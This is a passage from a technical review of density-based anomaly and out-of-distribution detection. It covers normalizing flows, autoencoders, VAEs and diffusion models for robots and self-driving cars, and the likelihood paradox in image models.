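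Computing an exact density is still slow because the divergence takes about one backward pass through the network per dimension at every solver step, or 25,600 passes per input for 512 features and 50 steps. A faster method multiplies the Jacobian of v on both sides by a random vector of +1s and −1s. The result is correct on average and needs only one pass per step, but it has random error from the off-diagonal entries, whose number grows with the square of the dimension. In a symmetric Jacobian whose off-diagonal entries are all 0.1, the standard deviation of this error is about 1 for eight readings and about 72 for 512 features. Reducing 72 to 1 by averaging would take more than 5,000 random vectors, and therefore about ten times as many passes as the exact calculation.

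Flow matching also trains the velocities but not their derivatives. An error of 0.01 · sin(100x) in the velocity never exceeds 0.01, but it can change the derivative by up to 1. Some detectors avoid this problem by leaving out the divergence, which is computed from those derivatives. One example is logpZO, a monitor for robot manipulation that scores only the noise vector.

### Features instead of pixels

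The density that a flow fitted to raw images assigns depends largely on local pixel patterns and can be higher for anomalies than for normal images. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) instead fits flows to the features that a pretrained image classifier computes just before its output. These features summarize what the classifier needs to recognize objects. The classifier stays unchanged, and the flow needs neither labels nor examples of anomalies.

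The flow was better at detecting images that differ strongly from the training data than new kinds of objects in ordinary photographs. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it detected pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.982, while ReAct, the best of the four other methods, reached 0.904. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the flow reached only 0.818 and ReAct 0.964. A different classifier raised the flow's AUROC on iNaturalist to 0.922, so the choice of features matters a great deal.

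Cook and colleagues rescaled every feature vector to length 1 because a vector's length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the image's content. Without this step, the AUROC on iNaturalist was 0.498, no better than guessing.

They also trained each flow for only one epoch, or one pass through the data. In a test with small photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.961 after the first epoch but 0.844 after a thousand. Longer training raised the density the flow assigned to anomalies as well as to normal images. The AUROC peaked long before the loss on held-out normal images began to rise, so the usual check for overfitting would have stopped training too late. The best stopping time also depends on the anomalies, which a designer with only normal data does not have. One epoch is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it may be wrong for a particular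 robot.

### Separate clusters

A flow can bend and stretch a Gaussian but can't split it into separate pieces. In one dimension, an invertible continuous function has to keep positions in order. For the robot that passes a pillar on the left or right, it maps the left cluster to negative codes and the right cluster to positive ones, so the pillar ends up at z = 0, where the Gaussian is highest. The density there can be low only if the determinant, which in one dimension is the slope of f, is tiny. To match the true density, the slope has to be about 1.3 at the cluster centres and 0.00000003 at the pillar. A detector that scores only p_Z would therefore rank the collision as the most normal position.

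*Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that trained flows often leave thin bridges of density between clusters. The flow then assigns too high a density to an anomaly that falls on a bridge. Adding layers can make the bridges thinner, but it takes more memory and computation and can make training unstable.

Their remedy changes the noise distribution so that it can have gaps of its own. It starts from a Gaussian π(z) and trains a small network a(z) that gives the probability of accepting a sample at z. Where a(z) is close to zero, nearly all samples are rejected and a gap forms. To limit the computation, the procedure accepts the T-th sample if it has rejected all the earlier ones. The resulting density is

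p(z) = (1 − α) a(z) π(z) / Z + α π(z),

where Z is the average acceptance probability and α = (1 − Z)^(T−1) is the chance that the first T − 1 samples are all rejected. With T = 100 and Z = 0.05, α is about 0.006, so the density in a gap can fall to 0.6 percent of the Gaussian's but no lower. Feng and colleagues learn a separate acceptance function for each object class. They also add a training objective, the information bottleneck, that balances an accurate overall density against keeping the classes distinguishable.

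They tested the method on an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. The detector was trained to recognize 15 of the 20 classes in the Pascal VOC image collection. The task was to separate its correct detections from unknown objects it had labeled as known ones. The new flow reached an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.915 for a flow with an ordinary Gaussian and 0.900 for the Mahalanobis distance. A detector based on a Gaussian mixture reached 0.931, which suggests that clusters were a problem for the ordinary flow. However, the new noise distribution reached only 0.919 when trained with class labels but no information bottleneck, so the training objective accounts for much of the improvement.

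Feng and colleagues also ran the method on a flying robot with an arm, built for industrial inspection. They trained its object detector on about 900 computer-generated images of a valve and a crawling robot, then tested it on another 855 generated images and 2,078 real ones. When few false detections were allowed through, the new flow kept more correct ones than the other methods. It needed little extra computing time or memory on the robot's onboard computer. But the normal cases were generated images and the anomalies were photographs, so the results may partly reflect differences in image style. The method also scores each image separately, without using the order in which the robot sees them.

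If the training data contain faults, a flexible flow can give them their own region of high density, as a kernel density estimate does. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection by Robust Density Estimation* (Liu, Tan and Zhou, 2022) presents RobustRealNVP, which ignores the training points with the lowest estimated density while it fits the flow. It also limits how sharply the flow can change, which smooths the density. Like the robust Mahalanobis distance, RobustRealNVP risks discarding rare but normal states. The smoothness limit could also worsen bridges between clusters, because separating clusters requires strong stretching.

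### Unfamiliar terrain

A legged robot can easily collect examples of safe ground by walking on it, but collecting examples of dangerous ground means risking a fall. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020) therefore trained a detector only on places where the four-legged robot ANYmal had stepped. About two and a half hours of walking in a park, a forest and farmland gave them 10,000 small image patches with colour and depth. An encoder turned each patch into features, and a flow with six affine coupling layers estimated the density of those features. Low density meant the ground might be unsafe.

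They tested the flow at a search-and-rescue training site. The best version used colour, depth and the direction each surface faces, and reached an AUROC of 0.951. An autoencoder, which scores each patch by its reconstruction error, reached 0.945 with the same inputs. This difference is smaller than the variation between the flow's training runs. The flow was slower, processing 23 images per second on a small onboard computer compared with 106 for the autoencoder.

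The encoder had to stay fixed while the flow was trained. When Wellhausen and colleagues trained both together from the same pretrained encoder, the AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.504, even though the training loss was lower. They suspect that the encoder had learned to ignore parts of the input because the flow can more easily assign a high density to simpler features.

A high AUROC did not guarantee a useful threshold either. With colour and plain depth as inputs, the AUROC was 0.846, but at a threshold that accepted 5 percent of the unsafe patches, the robot would have recognized only 43 percent of the safe ones in sunny conditions. Adding patches from new conditions helped, especially for rain. The detector clearly flagged a fire, which was absent from its training data, but it also flagged tall vegetation because that data contained only short grass.

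### Unknown objects on the road

A self-driving car needs to detect a lost tyre or crate on the road even if its vision network has no class for it. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin et al., 2019) tests this by having detectors score every pixel of a street image. Some of the test images are street scenes with animals and other objects pasted in. Others are real photographs from Lost and Found that show small objects on the road.

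The main measure is average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and average precision summarizes it over all thresholds. AUROC would be misleading because only about 0.3 percent of the pixels in the Lost and Found images are anomalous. A detector that finds all of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal pixels has an excellent AUROC, but only 23 percent of its flagged pixels are anomalous.

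Blum and colleagues fitted flows to the internal features of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. On images with pasted objects, their best version reached an average precision of 62.1 percent, more than any other method they tested. On real photographs, no version exceeded 4.7 percent, while the best method, which was trained with examples of unknown objects, reached 34.3 percent. The flows may have done better on pasted objects partly because they detected signs of pasting as well as unfamiliar objects. One version's average precision fell from 78.9 to 41.9 percent between two rounds of images with objects from the web, after the researchers made the pasted objects blend in better.

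Later detectors improved greatly, largely because they used better features. *FlowCLAS* (Lee, Leveugle and colleagues, 2024) fitted a flow to features from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large and varied image collection. Average precision on the Lost and Found validation images was 81.0 percent with DINOv2, compared with 15.0 percent with an older network of almost the same design but less varied training images.

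FlowCLAS also trains on artificial anomalies. It pastes unrelated objects into street scenes and trains the flow to keep their codes away from those of normal regions. A version of the detector reached 80.7 percent when trained with these objects and 62.6 percent without them. The full FlowCLAS system reached 88.8 percent. FastFlow, an earlier flow trained only on normal images, reached 8.9 percent even with strong DINOv2 features.

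PixOOD, another detector that uses DINOv2 features, needs no artificial anomalies and fits much simpler densities. According to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), it computes two numbers for every image patch and every known class, such as road or car: how strongly a small network assigns the patch to the class, and how far the patch's DINOv2 features are from the nearest typical example of the class. For each class, it fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to these numbers and compares the Gaussian's density with a reference density for anomalies. A patch is suspicious if it fits none of the classes. Giving each class its own density avoids the topology problem.

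In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) compare their detector of the same name with PixOOD. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, PixOOD reached 93.55 percent and LARAD 77.81 percent. On another benchmark, with larger and more varied anomalies, LARAD reached 96.59 percent and PixOOD 68.88 percent. LARAD learns from training images in which ordinary street objects have been moved onto the road. A traffic cone is normal beside the road but dangerous in the middle of a lane, and a density model that scores each patch by its appearance alone can easily miss the difference.

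Other recent detectors use models trained on both images and text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.5 percent on Lost and Found, up from 46.0 percent for the detector it builds on. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.01 percent. Small differences between papers mean little. For example, Lee and colleagues list the detector UNO at 81.8 percent and Mu and colleagues list it at 74.8 percent, possibly because they used different test sets.

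Scores also depend on which part of the image is scored. On the original Lost and Found images, de Martino and colleagues measured an average precision of 87.46 percent for PixOOD within the road area but only 0.20 percent over the whole image, because it flagged so much beside the road. The whole-image score probably exaggerates the problem, because according to Blum and colleagues, the original labels mark only the objects on the road and a rough outline of the road, so an unusual object beside the road would count as a false alarm. Fishyscapes labels the background too and leaves out anything that belongs to no known class.

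Speed is no longer a major problem. de Martino and colleagues increased PixOOD's speed on an embedded computer from about 4 to 75 images per second, well above their target of 25. Accuracy was lower on a railway test that scores whole images with artificial obstacles added. Average precision was 39.5 percent at the resolution used for the fastest setting. The most accurate version reached 56.8 percent at a much higher resolution, but it flagged about 30 percent of normal pixels when set to find 95 percent of obstacle pixels.

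## Autoencoders and diffusion models

A normalizing flow can compute an exact density because all its layers are invertible. Autoencoders and diffusion models do not need invertible layers. An autoencoder compresses an input and rebuilds it, while a diffusion model adds noise to an input and removes it. Both learn to do this for normal data, so a large difference between the original and the restored input suggests an anomaly. The difference is easy to compute even for images, but it can be small for inputs that are far from any normal data.

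### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder f compresses the input x to a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder g rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error on normal data, and the same error serves as the anomaly score for new inputs:

‖x − g(f(x))‖².

The code is too short to describe every possible input, so training tends to produce codes that describe how normal inputs differ from each other. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. When it was tested on 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, the shoe had the largest reconstruction error.

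An autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder keeps the directions in which normal data vary most. Its reconstruction error is the squared distance from the flat surface that those directions span. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this error ignores deviations along the surface and does not scale deviations away from it by their usual variance.

For the two speed sensors with a correlation of 0.9, an autoencoder with a code of one number keeps the direction in which both readings rise together. The contradictory pair (2, −2) stands out because its error is 8, compared with an average of 0.1 for normal pairs. But the pair (10, 10) has an error of 0, although both readings are ten standard deviations above their mean. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 105, larger than the 80 for (2, −2).

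### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a density to this design. It assumes that a code z is first drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder then turns z into an input x with some added noise, which gives a density p(x | z). The density p(x) is the average of p(x | z) over codes drawn from the prior. Computing this average directly would take far too long for images, because almost all codes contribute almost nothing to it.

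The encoder therefore outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could plausibly have produced x. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E_q averages over codes drawn from q(z | x). If the decoder's noise is Gaussian with variance v, log p(x | z) equals −‖x − g(z)‖² / 2v plus a constant, so this term measures reconstruction error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input is from the prior. If the encoder gives the j-th number of the code a mean mⱼ and a variance sⱼ², the divergence is ½ Σⱼ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²), which is large for codes far from zero.

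The exact relation to the log density is

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where p(z | x) is the true distribution of codes for x under the model. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is never higher than log p(x).

A VAE with a code of one number can model the speed sensors exactly. Each reading equals 0.95z plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The best encoder has a simple formula in this case, and with it the gap between the ELBO and the log density is zero. The negative log density is then the sum of a reconstruction term, −E_q[log p(x | z)], and the KL term:

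| Readings | Reconstruction term | KL term | −log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| (2, −2) | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| (10, 10) | 3 | 51 | 54 |

A detector that uses only the reconstruction term would miss (10, 10), which would pass a 99 percent test. One that uses only the KL term would find it but would rank the contradictory pair (2, −2) as more normal than (2, 2). The accelerator monitor by Saxena and Scheinker has a similar weakness. It measures only how far a code lies from the centre, so it can miss a strange beam profile that the encoder maps to an ordinary code.

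In a neural VAE, the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is rarely zero and can vary between inputs. The encoder was trained only on normal data, so its distribution q(z | x) may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar input. The negative ELBO then overstates how improbable the input is. This can help detection, but the negative ELBO may rank inputs differently from the negative log density. Drawing many codes from the encoder and averaging p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) gives a better estimate of p(x), but requires one decoder pass per code.

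Many detectors score inputs by reconstruction error alone, even when the network is a VAE. These scores have no fixed relation to the density p(x), and Mittag and colleagues caution against reading them as calibrated probabilities of an anomaly.

### How anomalies get a low error

If the code is as long as the input, the networks can learn to copy the input. Every input then has a reconstruction error near zero, and the detector finds no anomalies. Shortening the code prevents copying, but anomalies can still have a low error.

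*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every fully optimized linear autoencoder has zero reconstruction error on some points arbitrarily far from all the training data. The proof takes a normal point at the edge of the data, projects it onto the surface that the autoencoder can reproduce, and moves it outward along that surface.

Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way outside the range of their training data. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Bouman and Heskes give an example in which all normal points lie on a diagonal line. A network of such units reproduces these points perfectly, but also reproduces points much farther along the diagonal. Bouman and Heskes report similar failures in experiments with more complex tabular data and real images, even when the code was short.

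Reconstruction error can also be low between clusters. The decoder is continuous, so a code between the codes of two clusters produces an output between the clusters, much like the bridges in a normalizing flow. In images, anomalies often share edges, textures and colours with normal data, so a decoder that can reconstruct these features may also be able to reconstruct an unfamiliar object.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which Bouman and Heskes review:

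- A memory module restricts the decoder to combinations of stored normal codes. This limits extrapolation, but it also makes normal reconstructions much worse and training more complicated.
- A density or distance in the space of codes can catch inputs like (10, 10). It does not always work, because the encoder can give an anomaly a code close to those of normal data.
- Training with artificial anomalies teaches the network to turn a distorted input back into a normal one. Results on benchmarks are promising, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from fixing extrapolation.
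- A normalized autoencoder treats the reconstruction error as an energy, which defines a density proportional to exp(−error). Training then has to raise the error outside the normal data, because the total probability must equal 1.

### Predicting driving failures

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) used reconstruction error to predict when a simulated car would crash or leave the road. Its monitor, SelfOracle, was trained on 124,638 camera images of normal driving on three tracks. SelfOracle averages the errors of the most recent images so a single odd frame does not raise an alarm.

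To set its threshold without examples of failures, SelfOracle fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to the errors in normal driving. The expected false-alarm rate is the fraction of this distribution above the threshold. For one dataset, where the fitted distribution had a mean error of 0.038, a threshold of 0.056 would give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 0.065 would give 1 percent.

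The test consisted of 72 simulations with three steering networks. Nine used normal conditions, and the others added darkness, rain, snow, fog, or darkness combined with bad weather. A warning counted only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. With the 5 percent threshold, a VAE warned of 77 percent of failures. It raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of the windows in normal conditions and in 11.9 percent of the safe windows in changed conditions. With the 1 percent threshold, it warned of 56 percent of failures, and the false-alarm rates were 0.2 and 5.2 percent. The paper's introduction pairs the 77 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but its detailed results do not support that combination.

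The VAE's density model added little, since a plain autoencoder with one hidden layer detected 72 percent of failures at the looser threshold and 60 percent at the stricter one. Both models did far better than a method based on distances to training images in a pretrained network's feature space, which detected 33 percent at the looser threshold.

SelfOracle may have detected bad weather more than approaching failures. In changed conditions, only 28 percent of the VAE's alarms at the looser threshold came before a failure. Predictions were also nearly as good six seconds before a failure as closer to it. Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be because the weather in their simulations changed gradually, so signs of it were visible long before the car left the road.

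Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a simulated emergency brake. One network uses camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a reinforcement learning policy brakes based on that estimate. The distance network was usually off by about half a metre. In one episode with heavy rain, its error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

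They trained their VAE on 8,160 images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. For each new image, the detector samples several latent codes from the VAE and measures the squared error of each reconstruction. It compares these errors with those of held-out normal images and combines the results into a conformal martingale, a number that becomes large if many of the reconstructions have unusually high errors. It then accumulates this evidence across images in a running sum and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

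In 92 of 200 test episodes, the rain setting rose above 20. With ten reconstructions per image, the detector detected the heavy rain in all 92 and raised no false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was 19 frames, or just under a second, in which a car at 90 km/h covers about 23 metres. This is a strong result for one kind of change, but Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm settings by searching for a short average delay, which requires examples of heavy rain, and another designer may not know what change to expect.

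They also tested deep support vector data description, a network that maps normal images close to a fixed point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It detected all 92 episodes after an average of 13 frames, again without false alarms, and needed about 2 milliseconds per image. New images arrived every 50 milliseconds, and the VAE needed 37 milliseconds for ten reconstructions and 75 for twenty. Detection in this task therefore did not require reconstructing the image.

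In another test, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Like SelfOracle, it detected unfamiliar images but could not determine whether the car was in danger.

### Later comparisons

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with ensembles of steering networks, using the networks' disagreement about the steering angle as the anomaly score. The comparison used 265 failures and the F₃ measure, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct and gives more weight to the share of failures detected. SelfOracle averaged 75 out of 100, and the ensembles averaged 90 to 94.

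In extreme weather, SelfOracle scored 92, compared with 87 for ensembles of five or ten networks and 100 for an ensemble of fifty. Its score fell to 57 when the weather was sunny and the failures came from defects in the steering network. It detected only 41 percent of these failures three seconds ahead, while the ensembles detected 81 to 87 percent. The images looked normal, so a model of images had little to detect. Grewal and colleagues reported each method's results at the threshold that worked best for it in the test, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

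These results differ from those of Haider and colleagues, whose ensembles consistently did worse than prediction error. Their networks predicted the next state, while Grewal and colleagues' networks predicted the steering angle, which is more directly related to staying on the road.

Image reconstruction also has difficulty detecting dangerous traffic, since a car about to run a red light can look ordinary in a single image. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looked for moments in collision-free simulated drives at which a small change could cause a collision. It compared random choice, SelfOracle's VAE retrained on images from the new simulator, and its own method, Foresee, which considers how nearby vehicles and pedestrians move. For a driving system called InterFuser, Foresee led to significantly more collisions than either alternative in most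 settings. For another, Transfuser, Foresee's lead over random choice was smaller than its lead over SelfOracle, so reconstruction error was not clearly better than chance.

Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors on labelled failures of a driving planner to predict large errors in the planned path. A monitor that used the planner's internal features achieved an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path achieved 0.924. SelfOracle uses none of these three inputs, so part of its weakness may come from using only images rather than from lacking access to the driving network's internal features.

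### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step takes a normal data point x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and trains a network D to predict x from the result. Training covers many values of σ, from barely visible noise to noise that hides the data almost completely. To score a new input, the detector adds noise, removes it with a single pass through the network, and measures the error:

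‖x − D(x + σε, σ)‖²,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a similar purpose to the short code in an autoencoder. The network cannot copy the input, because the noise hides part of it, so it has to fill in the missing information based on what is common in normal data.

The best possible denoiser returns the average of all normal points that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by their probability. For a noisy input y = x + σε, this average is

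D(y, σ) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the density of normal data after adding noise. The gradient ∇ points in the direction in which log p_σ rises fastest, and the denoiser moves the input that way. The error therefore depends on the slope of the log density near the input, not on its height. For a single Gaussian variable, the average error gives the same ranking as the negative log density, but in general the ranking depends on σ.

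How well the detector works depends heavily on σ, as in the example of the robot that passes a pillar 3 metres to its left or right. With σ = 0.5 metres, the average squared error of an ideal denoiser is 2.3 at the pillar and 0.06 at the centre of either cluster, so the detector clearly flags the collision. With σ = 0.01, the error is about 0.0001 at both places, because there is hardly any noise to remove. With σ = 30, the noise hides which side the robot was on, and the denoiser returns a position near the overall average, which is at the pillar. The error is then about 0.1 at the pillar and 8.9 at the centre of either cluster, so the detector ranks normal driving as more anomalous than the collision.

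A suitably weighted sum of a diffusion model's denoising errors over all noise levels gives an evidence lower bound like that of a VAE. A score from one level or a few random levels lacks this direct link to the density, but it needs only one network pass per level, which takes far less compute than an exact density from a continuous flow.

### Unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning

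Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset of transitions, without letting it try new actions. Many methods train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after action a in state s. Each update moves this estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the immediate reward, a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

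Suppose three actions in state s′ are all worth 10, but the dataset contains only the first. The network might estimate their values as 10, 7 and 14. A policy trained to choose high-value actions then selects the third, and the 14 enters the estimates for earlier states. Trying the action would correct the estimate to 10, but this isn't possible with a fixed dataset, so the error can spread and grow as training continues.

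Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use denoising error to detect out-of-distribution actions. Their method, DOSER, trains one diffusion model on the dataset's actions, given the state, and another on its states. It flags an action whose denoising error exceeds a high percentile, often the 99th, of the errors on the training data. For some datasets with a narrow range of behaviour, they lowered the threshold to the 80th percentile, which flags a fifth of the dataset's own actions.

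One test of the detector added random noise to the actions in 5,000 state-action pairs from a dataset of simulated robot control. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the detector wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the original actions. When the noise had a scale of 0.5, it found only 58 percent of the altered actions, although the AUROC was 0.964. It found 97 percent at a scale of 1, with an AUROC of 0.998, and all of them at a scale of 5, with an AUROC of 1.

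Large random changes to actions are an easy test. In HalfCheetah, one of the tasks in the study, each action sets six motors to values between −1 and 1. Noise with a scale of 5 pushes at least one motor outside this range more than 99.99 percent of the time, so checking the range alone would detect almost every altered action. A policy in training is more likely to choose actions that are within the range but slightly different from those in the dataset. The detector missed 42 percent of actions altered with small noise, which is probably a better guide to how it would perform on such a policy.

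Wang and colleagues also compared the denoising error with the negative log density. The correlation was 0.97 for an artificial mixture of four Gaussians, where the true density is known, and 0.78 for HalfCheetah data. For HalfCheetah, however, the reference density came from a VAE, which may itself be inaccurate when the dataset contains several distinct ways of acting.

DOSER penalizes some unfamiliar actions and rewards others. It uses a separate network to predict the state that follows an action. If that state is also unfamiliar, or has a lower estimated value than the state after the best familiar action, training lowers the action's value. Otherwise, the action receives a small bonus. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the policy scored 63.0, compared with 58.8 when training penalized all unfamiliar actions, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Across nine tasks, DOSER averaged 93.2,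 barely above the 93.0 of the best earlier method, which uses a VAE. DOSER depends on accurate predictions of the next state. When Wang and colleagues used a prediction network from an early stage of training, performance on one dataset could fall below that of the version that penalizes every unfamiliar action.

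## Why anomalies can receive high likelihood

A density-based detector works only if anomalies receive lower densities than normal data. Neural density models can violate this condition even when they fit the normal data well. The density a model assigns to an input is also called the input's likelihood. Researchers speak of a likelihood paradox when a model assigns higher likelihood to foreign data than to its training data. The paradox is best documented for images, and its competing explanations have different implications for low-dimensional data such as the lander's eight readings.

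### House numbers and clothing

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow with coupling layers, on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Because each image has 3,072 pixel values, the average log density of a house number was about 3,300 bits higher. For a flow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), new clothing images averaged 2.96 bits per dimension and handwritten digits (MNIST) averaged 1.83.

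Flows trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to images like those they were trained on, as did variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows barely changed the result. Early stopping would not have helped either, because the house numbers had higher likelihood throughout training.

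A flow trained on CIFAR-10 tends to give the house numbers in SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but a flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as a detector requires. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report an AUROC of 0.055 for Glow in the first case and 0.991 in the second.

Nalisnick and colleagues also looked at the two terms of the flow's log density. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as expected, but the determinant term was much higher. A flow whose determinant was the same for every input also showed the paradox, so the determinant is not the whole cause. For that flow, an approximate calculation suggested that the cause was variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the pixels in house numbers vary less, so these images lie inside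 the region that CIFAR-10 occupies. Fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

### The typical set

A Gaussian in many dimensions shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a sample is the sum of their squares, which averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The log density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so the origin's log density is about 500 nats higher than a typical sample's. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms and corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.)

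Despite this high density, samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about 31.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7. This shell is the typical set, the region where −log p(x) is close to its average over samples, which is the entropy of the distribution.

If a fault halves the standard deviation of every number, the squared length averages 250, and the log-density of the faulty data is on average 375 nats higher than that of the training data. Practically every faulty sample then has a higher density than every normal one, so a detector that uses −log p as its anomaly score has an AUROC of about 0.

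Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that separates the causes of such a gap. Let P be the distribution of normal data, Q that of the anomalies, p_θ the model's density and H the entropy. Then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

Normal data have the higher average log density only when the left side is positive. In the Gaussian example, the model is exact, so KL(P ‖ p_θ) is 0. The anomalies differ from the model by KL(Q ‖ p_θ) = 318 nats, which raises the left side. But their entropy is 693 nats lower than that of normal data, so the left side is −375 nats. Anomalies can therefore differ greatly from normal data and still have a higher likelihood if they vary much less.

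### Competing explanations

In the follow-up *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the paradox to this mismatch between a model's typical set and its regions of highest density. If they are right, images of house numbers would be like points near the Gaussian's origin, which have high density but almost never appear in a sample.

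Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the paradox to input complexity instead. Simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. One of their experiments, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), simplifies images of random noise by averaging over blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rises as the images get simpler. This account fits the constant-colour images and the direction of the paradox, since house numbers have large plain areas and CIFAR-10 photographs have more detail. The effect extends beyond flows, as *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also dominates a diffusion model's likelihood bound at low noise levels.

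Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding noise only to the house numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, was enough to raise the AUROC from near 0 to near 1. The noise didn't change what the images showed, so their content can't have determined the ranking. However, noise also makes an image less like the training photographs, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of entropy from that of the KL term.

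Kirichenko and colleagues explain why flows assign higher likelihood to simple images. If a coupling layer can predict a pixel accurately from its neighbours, it can subtract the prediction and magnify the small remaining error, and the large scale raises the determinant. Suppose the error is usually 0.1 in textured areas and 0.01 in plain ones. The layer can then use scales of 10 and 100, so each plain pixel value adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, more than a textured one. A thousand such values add 2,300 nats, which is about the log-likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so the layer's predictions work just as well on images unlike the training data.

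Preventing a layer from using neighbouring pixels is not enough to fix the problem. In one experiment, each layer had to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half or the reverse. The first layer learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. But when Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the network inside each coupling layer so that it could pass on less information, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. A flow trained on faces also improved, although it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The training data were unchanged, so the design of the network must be part of the cause.

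In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the paradox comes from estimation error. They find it implausible that the CIFAR-10 distribution would ever produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of house numbers under that distribution is zero, and any positive density is a model error. The typical-set account holds only if the two distributions overlap, and no detector can perfectly separate overlapping distributions. Yet Kim and Yoon separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.995 using only the similarity of image features, which suggests that the two distributions hardly overlap.

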